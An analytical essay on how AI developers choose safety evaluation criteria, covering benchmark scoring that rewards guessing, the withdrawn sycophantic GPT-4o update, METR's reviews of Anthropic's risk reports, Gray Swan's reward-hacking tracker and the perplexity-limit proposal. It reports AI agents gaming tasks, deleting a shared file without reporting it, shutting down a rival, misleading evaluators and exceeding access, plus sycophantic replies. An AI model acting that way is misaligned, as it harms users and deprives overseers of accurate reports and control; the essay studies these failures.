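| Severity of harm | Most safety benchmarks have no measure of it | Cost of expert judgement |
| Unforeseen failures and long-term use | Few suitable tests exist | Cost and technical difficulty |
| Consistency across attempts and interfaces | Methods exist but evaluators seldom use them | Cost of repeated and manual testing |

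Confidentiality explains the lack of detailed public tests for weapons better than neglect does. A detailed public test on making a pathogen could help an attacker, and future models might learn the answers during training. Developers can still publish a summary of the result without the questions.

Confidentiality is harder to justify for training data. Reuel and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that developers avoid some kinds of documentation because it might expose unlawful use of data. In that case, secrecy protects the company, not the public. Developers could publish their total energy use without revealing much about how they built the model, and the interviews suggest that they don't mainly because it is a low priority.

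Cost explains fairly well why oversight experiments and realistic agent trials are missing. It explains less well why consistency goes untested, at least when a model can be tested through an API. Asking each question three times triples the cost of a multiple-choice test, but such tests are cheap compared with the long agent tasks that developers already run. Testing through a chat page is harder, because Encarnación and colleagues had to automate a web browser and space out their questions.

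Bias is the safety property that best fits the neglect hypothesis. Researchers have many tests for it and outsiders run them regularly, but Reuel and colleagues found that developers' own reporting had declined. Cost and secrecy explain little of that decline. No one has compared the bias tests that developers dropped with those they kept, so it is unclear whether a low correlation with capability contributed to it.

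None of these counts can show whether a developer acted on a result after publishing it.

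## What happened when honesty was missing from the criteria?

Two cases give some idea of the harm a missing test can cause, which counting benchmarks can't show. Popular tests gave language models no credit for saying they didn't know, and the models kept inventing answers. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT without testing the update for sycophancy, then withdrew the update within days.

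### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model produces, often in a confident tone. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that such guessing persists partly because of how evaluators score tests. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns zero. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess might be right.

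The small gains from guessing accumulate over a test. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that admits ignorance scores 70, while the one that always guesses scores about 73 but gives its user about 27 false answers. If each question had four answer options, random guessing would raise its score to 77.5 on average.

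Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks to see how common this scoring is. They took eight from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, and added SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, for example, a model gets the same score for a faulty repair as for admitting that it can't fix the problem.

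The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, an honest reply may score lower than an inaccurate one. The instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, which could describe "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues surveyed only ten benchmarks, and they chose prominent leaderboards, mostly of capability tests. HELM's separate safety leaderboard includes BBQ, where the right answer is often that the text doesn't give enough information. The survey is therefore good evidence about the scores that attract the most attention, but not about all testing.

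Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this doesn't show whether a model invents answers. As Kalai and colleagues explain, a model could invent every answer and still be perfectly calibrated if it stated 0% confidence each time.

A test suite that scores only right answers penalizes abstention, because a model that learns to admit ignorance loses the points it used to win by lucky guesses. Neglected properties usually just go unscored. If a suite has no privacy test, for example, a developer who improves privacy loses no points.

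### How large should the penalty be?

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to take points away for wrong answers. Let $p$ be the chance that the model's answer is right and $k$ the number of points it loses if the answer is wrong. With one point for a right answer and zero for abstaining, the expected score from answering is

$$p - k(1 - p)$$

If a wrong answer costs three points, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns $0.1 - 3 \times 0.9 = -2.6$, so the model should abstain. Answering pays only when the expected score is above zero, which means

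$$p > \frac{k}{1 + k}$$

For $k = 3$, the threshold is 75%. An evaluator who wants models to answer only above a certain confidence $t$ can set $t = k/(1+k)$ and solve for the penalty:

$$k = \frac{t}{1 - t}$$

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of one point, 75% requires three, and 90% requires nine. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for 75%, but their formula gives 3.) With the three-point penalty, the honest model in the earlier example still scores 70, while the guesser falls from 73 to −8.

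Some human exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have long deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state the confidence threshold in the instructions for each question. A cautious model does better when the penalty is heavy, and a bold one does better when it is light. If the penalty is secret, the ranking depends on which model happens to suit it. Stating the threshold lets one model adapt and do well at every level.

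They also want the penalty in established benchmarks because they doubt that separate hallucination tests will be enough. They compare the problem with models that begin too many replies with "Certainly". One test can cure that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's scores on other tests, whereas admitting ignorance lowers its score on every test with right-or-wrong scoring.

Whether one extra test is enough to offset the gain from guessing depends on its weight and its penalty. Suppose a suite averages ten tests of 100 questions, and the guesser gains three points on each of nine. If the tenth takes off one point per wrong answer, the guesser loses 24 points there but still finishes 0.3 points ahead on average. If the tenth takes off three points per wrong answer, the guesser loses 78 and finishes 5.1 points behind. This assumes that the model guesses on every test, but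 a model that could recognise the penalised test might abstain only on that one.

### Objections and other causes

Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because models hallucinate before anyone has trained them to do well on tests. Kalai and colleagues devote much of their paper to this earlier stage, pretraining. They compare writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. They show that a model errs at least about twice as often in writing as in judging, if it is well calibrated and there are many more possible wrong answers than right ones.

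If a person's birthday isn't in the training text, a model can't distinguish it from the other 364 dates, because nothing about the person's name reveals it. The share of facts like this that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of the share that never appear. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The theory is based on an earlier one by Kalai and Vempala, which defines truth oddly. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the earlier theory counts any statement that could appear in the source documents as a fact. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 paper avoids this by dividing statements into valid ones and errors, but it still assumes that the training text contains no mistakes.

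Real training text contains mistakes, and models repeat some of them. Other errors come from weak reasoning. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step, spelled the word out and counted one. A better model fixed that error without a change in how answers were scored.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The false answers come from pretraining, and the scoring argument is meant to explain why later training doesn't remove more of them.

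The weak point is the step from incentives to behaviour. Kalai and colleagues prove which test-taking strategy scores best, but they don't train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare them. Developers can reward abstention in training even if public benchmarks don't. The paper reproduces OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. This fits the argument, but reinforcement learning could harm calibration for reasons unrelated to benchmarks.

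Evaluators also disagree about which tasks should penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues would add confidence targets to SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that runs independent tests of AI models, argues that models should never make up facts but that attempts which might fail are useful in work such as coding. Whether a penalty makes sense depends largely on how easily the user can check the result. A programmer can run automated tests on a doubtful fix, while someone who asks for a birthday can usually check the answer only by looking it up.

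### How leading models scored in late 2026

Artificial Analysis made its argument when it launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, in November 2025. All but three of the models it tested at the time were more likely to answer a hard question wrongly than correctly. The current version has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

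$$H = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

A rate of 59% means that when the model failed to give a fully correct answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time. The rest of the time it gave a partial answer or didn't attempt one. The denominator leaves out right answers, so the rate is not the share of all the model's answers that are false.

This definition can mislead. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its rate is 10/40, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, its rate doubles to 10/20, even though it makes no more mistakes. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and be useless. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The net score deducts one point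 for each wrong answer, so by the formula above, answering is worthwhile when the model is more than 50% confident.

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came second on Artificial Analysis' general ranking, the Intelligence Index, in November 2026 with a hallucination rate of 59%. Just below it were Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with 60 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with 59. In October, Carbon's hallucination rate was 11% and that of Opus 5.5 was 50%, so two models one point apart on the index behaved very differently when they didn't know an answer. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate of all at 4%.

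The published scores are enough to calculate how often some of these models were right and wrong. The table shows these rates and what the scores would be if each wrong answer lost three points. It includes Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy in October. The figures are rounded after the calculation.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score if a wrong answer costs 3 |
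|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 45 |

Of the three models, Fable 5.1 ranks first on accuracy and Carbon last, but either penalty reverses the order. Carbon gave about a quarter as many wrong answers as Fable 5.1. The last column may be unfair to the two Claude models, which might have declined more questions if the instructions had stated a three-point penalty.

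The hallucination rate also affects the general ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in the index and the non-hallucination rate, $1 - H$, a weight of 5%. The difference between 50% and 11% gives Carbon about two index points, so Opus 5.5 would probably rank slightly higher than Carbon if the index left out the non-hallucination rate. GPT-6.2 Astra would gain about 2.4 points if it had Carbon's hallucination rate and its own accuracy stayed the same.

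Even this small weight can make guessing unprofitable. If $A$ is the share of questions a model gets right, one more answer raises the index only when the chance of being right is greater than

$$\frac{1}{2(1 - A) + 1 - H}$$

The formula compares the gain in accuracy, weighted double, with the rise in the hallucination rate. The threshold is about 58% for Carbon and about 84% for Opus 5.5, and it would be zero under right-or-wrong scoring. This supports Kalai and colleagues' view that changing an influential ranking can change the incentive, though the other tests in the index keep their own scoring rules.

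Hallucination rates had already fallen a good deal by then. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Gemini 3 Pro first for both accuracy and net score despite its hallucination rate of 88%. Its successor's rate was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions from the test in October, so the 51% isn't comparable with the later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

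These improvements followed the test's launch and its addition to the general index in January 2026. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reported that Artificial Analysis dropped three older tests, including MMLU-Pro, at the same time. But customers had been complaining about invented answers for years, so developers might have worked on the problem anyway. The improvements also show that developers can reduce guessing while many popular benchmarks still reward it, which weakens the strongest version of the scoring argument.

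Developers now advertise hallucination rates too, but the numbers depend greatly on the test. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later, according to Fortune (2026). The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4% in the same edit. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the models' performance. Rates of 2% and 51% for the same model clearly don't measure the same thing, and readers can't tell from the term "hallucination rate" alone how many hard questions the model faced or whether the denominator includes right answers.

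### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a different failure of honesty from inventing answers. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the update was clearly causing problems. The company changed the model's hidden instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

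OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) says that the updated model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for affirmations and ChatGPT replied with lines celebrating hunger.

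In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in April, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term user feedback. The developer Simon Willison called that account "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, published in May, and compared it to a good investigation of a system failure (Willison, 2025). Together, the two accounts show which checks OpenAI relied on.

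| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
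| Sycophancy test | Whether the model was too eager to please | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI also ran safety tests, but the ones that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The company used its honesty tests, which covered hallucination and deception, more to track progress than to decide whether to release a model.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The company's Model Spec, its public description of how models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots. But it had no release test for any of these problems. The expert testers didn't specifically mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style.

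OpenAI therefore had to weigh good scores and happy users against a vague unease among its testers. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured something close to what OpenAI had trained the model to do. During reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's replies and adjusts the model to produce more replies that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which looked beneficial by itself, weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. If people tend to approve of replies that agree with them, training on their approval will make a model more agreeable, and this will look like an improvement in a trial that measures approval.

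With a sycophancy test, OpenAI could at least have identified and measured what made the testers uneasy. Such tests existed by then. Ren and colleagues had run one in 2024 and found that more capable chat models did worse on it. But nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that it left sycophancy out because more capable models did worse. The company said it had been slower to formalise its review of general behaviour than its review of recognised safety risks, and had not made people's growing use of ChatGPT for personal advice a primary focus. The case is strong evidence that a missing criterion can have consequences, but it only weakly supports the neglect hypothesis's explanation of why criteria are left out.

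The OpenAI case is also weak evidence of how often this happens. OpenAI investigated because the failure was obvious within days and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. A subtler fault might have gone unnoticed, and nobody publishes an investigation when an untested property turns out to be fine. Estimating how often this happens would require a record of many releases, the tests each one went through, and the problems that appeared afterwards.

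It is also hard to say how much of the harm from sycophantic chatbots came from an update that users had for only a few days. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) examines the incident in response to journalist Kashmir Hill's article about chatbot answers that sent people "spiraling".

### What OpenAI changed

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when users liked the model. The company also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, let some users volunteer to try updates early, and publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle.

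Some later releases do report sycophancy evaluations. xAI reported one for Grok 4.1, and OpenAI included one in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5.

Launch announcements have also begun to cover how models behave. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has a section on safety and alignment. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described a new test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI based the test on an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, so this criterion was also added after a failure.

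## When do safety criteria gain weight?

Developers now report less about bias, but other safety results have delayed releases and interrupted training. But several of these results concern dangers that grow with capability, so they are weaker evidence about other safety properties.

### Government rules and interventions

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Two of the four risks that signatories must always assess, loss of control and harmful manipulation, depend on a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. Signatories must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and may release a model only if its risk stays within that limit. They must also report their evaluations to the EU's AI Office and, in most cases, let independent evaluators test the model.

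The Act's duties for these developers began in August 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission can fine them from August 2026. The four risks therefore carry legal weight whether or not tests for them correlate with capability. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether these risks have changed a decision, because developers send their full reports to the AI Office and not to the public.

The US government has changed AI model releases, but its criteria are unclear. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most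 advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework. Without them, outsiders can't tell which test results, if any, prompted these interventions. The administration has also encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

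### Results that delayed releases and training

The best-documented case of a test result holding back a release is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. In *Claude Mythos*, a review of the model's system card, the blogger thezvi calls it the first model since GPT-2 in 2019 that a developer initially withheld from the public altogether. Because attackers could have used it to find unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, Anthropic gave it only to selected partners so that they could fix their software first.

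Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later described what the company lost by delaying a release, in a reply to a critic that thezvi reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thinks the company gave up a large part of a lead of several months. He has an obvious interest in presenting the delay as a sacrifice, but Anthropic would have had little reason to wait if it had ignored its cyber evaluation results.

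The Mythos system card also covered alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend. Mythos took fewer unwanted actions on those tests than earlier models, but it still wasn't released. That decision was based on the cyber results, which measured a capability. Skill at finding security flaws tends to rise with general programming skill, so evaluators who looked only at criteria that track capability would still have noticed Mythos's cyber skill.

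Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are better evidence that a safeguard can carry weight. Amodei says the company wants to let almost no dangerous requests through, so it accepts that the filters block many harmless ones. Biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive.

Because dangerous requests are rare, a filter meant to stop them can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It will block about 1,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one it stops. A company that judged its models only by customer satisfaction would loosen the filter.

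Misbehaviour by AI agents has also interrupted training. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The Greek technology site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning after a wave of such incidents.

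This is the strongest evidence that safety properties are not simply neglected. Two leading developers slowed their work because of a propensity, namely what an agent does when it could break a rule. But as with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, they acted after something had gone wrong. None of these accounts mentions a benchmark score that prompted a pause.

The developers' written policies also don't guarantee that they would act on a bad result. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company handles risks from more capable models. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the third version as a plan that the company can change at any time, though it gives the chief executive, the board and some others a chance to veto big advances in capability. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was replying to, complained that this version drops earlier commitments to slow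 down or stop if Anthropic can't show that the risk is under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes his view that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and need a change of culture more than specific new rules. This is one person's judgement, but few people were better placed to see what happened to the results in those reports. Long safety reports are therefore weak evidence that a company gives safety much weight.

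### Shared safety tests

A criterion can gain weight when a shared test lets customers compare models from different developers. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, aims to provide such a test. It cites a survey by Röttger and colleagues, who found that by March 2024 evaluators had tested leading models on only 12 of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018.

HELM Safety tests 24 models from 2023 and 2024 on the same five benchmarks, which cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. A model's overall score is the average of its five results, one of which is accuracy on BBQ. A fifth of the safety score may therefore reflect reasoning ability more than a lack of bias.

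The scores also depend on how hard the testers try to break a model's safeguards. Kaiyom and colleagues ran nine models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, with and without text added by an automated jailbreaking method. The added text lowered scores by 25.9% on average and changed the ranking. Claude 3 Haiku fell from second place to fourth, and the small version of Llama 3 rose from sixth to third. The rank correlation between scores with and without the added text, calculated from the published scores, is 0.77.

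Grading was also a problem. Two language models graded the answers on every benchmark except BBQ. Kaiyom and colleagues also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model with the best overall safety score, as a grader, but it often refused to grade harmful text. It graded only 73% of the hardest set of answers, while GPT-4o graded all of them. Capability benchmarks on mathematics or programming don't usually have this problem.

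Kaiyom and colleagues don't claim that a high score makes a model safe. The best models already scored close to the maximum, yet some complied with obviously harmful requests. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, wrote an email persuading strangers to send the user money.

AILuminate, a shared benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard and grades systems on a five-step scale from "poor" to "excellent". A buyer can write such a grade into a contract more easily than a table of percentages. HELM Safety and AILuminate both make safety results easier to compare, but neither can stop a developer from releasing a model with a bad score.

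### What the makers of safety benchmarks think

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks about how people use their work. The interviews took place between November 2025 and January 2026. Four of the developers were from industry and one was from academia, and their benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language.

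The developers hoped their benchmarks would measure progress, compare models and hold companies to account, but they seldom knew whether anyone used them. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but couldn't tell whether any company had adopted it. The developers didn't use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations. Those in industry relied on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

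Companies use these internal tests to make decisions and update the tests as new problems appear. A safety property can therefore affect a company's decisions even if the company reports no public benchmark for it. Companies rarely share these tests with outsiders.

Public safety benchmarks also tend to go out of date. Only one of the five developers updated a benchmark regularly, and that developer gave each dataset an expected expiry date because models soon learn published questions. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and didn't plan to, citing the cost and the lack of incentives. One of them had dropped plans for improvements because it saw no sign that anyone was using the benchmark. An unused test thus gets worse, which gives people another reason not to use it, and this can happen however strongly the test correlates with capability.

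People who label data for safety tests often disagree about the right answers. The developer working on mental health said even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful, and the team needed training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling. Some of the developers saw disagreement as a defect to remove, while another thought a good benchmark should record it because people in different parts of the world have different stereotypes. Both approaches take more work than marking answers to mathematics problems.

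Five interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. Li and colleagues found most participants through their own contacts and social media, and people may describe their work flatteringly. The findings are more useful as explanations to test on a larger group. Li and colleagues suggest that a standards body such as NIST could collect feedback on how companies use safety benchmarks and pass it on to the benchmarks' developers.

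### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers can look at evidence that a public benchmark doesn't contain. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models would act against people's intentions, together with a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In that report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that the models' actions would contribute to a later catastrophe to be very low but "not fully negligible".

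Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since taken part in METR's pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In a June progress report, METR (2026) plotted incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what the user wanted. This kind of chart shows how severe incidents are, which most safety benchmarks leave out.

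In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. The evidence for the change came from propensity tests, which were controlled experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour. In one, several agents competed for resources, and Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival. The model also misled evaluators about the quality of its work.

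METR reviewed that conclusion in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

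The argument that a model can be trusted because it isn't yet capable of doing harm gets weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic treated misalignment as an important criterion and devoted much of its report to it, but Jurkovic and colleagues found a judgement about the models' capabilities more convincing than the evidence about their behaviour. The reason may be that the science is immature. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests in particular.

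METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also reached a similar conclusion, this time about AI systems that carry out AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list an updated threshold for this risk among the recent changes to the company's policy. A company that can revise its own threshold doesn't necessarily have to act when its models cross it.

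METR's independence also has limits. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for a separate METR report in November on how fast the company's AI development was accelerating, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster.

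The reviews can still influence what a company writes. After examining an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version along the lines they had discussed. But METR has no power to stop a release, and it depends on the companies for access.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Another kind of outside scrutiny requires only access to the finished model. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It covers 17 benchmarks, including resistance to chemical and biological misuse, sycophancy and bias. The company keeps its questions private so they don't end up in training data.

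*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark for reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task without really doing it. Gray Swan tests each agent on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space on a shared system. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which the agent cheated and averages it over the 25 scenarios.

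Cheating rates for 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents get many chances to cheat in an ordinary day. Given 20 independent chances, an agent with a 4.1% rate would have a 57% probability of cheating at least once, and an agent with a 0.8% rate would have a probability of about 15%.

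Gray Swan's results also show why a single safety ranking would mislead. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for reward hacking, but iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two Google models did best on prompt injection. Attackers got control of Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A buyer whose agents read emails from strangers might reasonably care more about prompt injection than reward hacking.

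Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It has developed 12 benchmarks with Nvidia and still published Nvidia's poor results. But the questions are private, which makes it harder for other researchers to check whether the 25 scenarios are typical of real work.

Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. It is too new to tell whether buyers or developers will act on it. Hallucination rates did fall after Artificial Analysis began publishing them, though perhaps for other reasons.

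### The dispute over perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that people need such limits to stay in control. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the limits could change as safeguards improved.

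To set them, OpenAI suggests using perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually appeared at position $i$ in a text of $N$ tokens, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

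Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to the four tokens of a short text. Its perplexity is about 2.8, which means its average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model that gave each a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Perplexity suits this purpose for the same reason Databricks and Hugging Face wanted monotonic benchmarks. It improves steadily with more data and computing power, and it doesn't saturate as quickly as an exam. Developers can also calculate it during pretraining, so a limit based on it could take effect early.

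Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. One reason is that different models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, $e^{-40}$, but one splits it into 25 tokens and the other into 20. Their perplexities are $e^{1.6}$ and $e^{2}$, or about 5.0 and 7.4, although they predicted the passage equally well. Dividing the log probability by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve that problem, but companies would still have to test their models on the same text. OpenAI calculated its published figures on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

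Pachocki also accepts that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, went further on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on perplexity would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving that score.

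That last objection also matters for safety. Gray Swan says models often learn to cheat during training that rewards them for passing a check. If a limit on perplexity led developers to do more of this training, they could stay within the limit while their models became more capable and more likely to cheat. OpenAI's suggestion to use other evaluations alongside perplexity would help only if those evaluations detected these changes.

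Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure safeguards. Suppose two companies have models with the same perplexity on the same text. One company's monitoring catches 95% of an agent's attempts to turn off a security check, and the other's catches 40%. Both models would reach the limit at the same time, but only the first company might have good grounds for going further.

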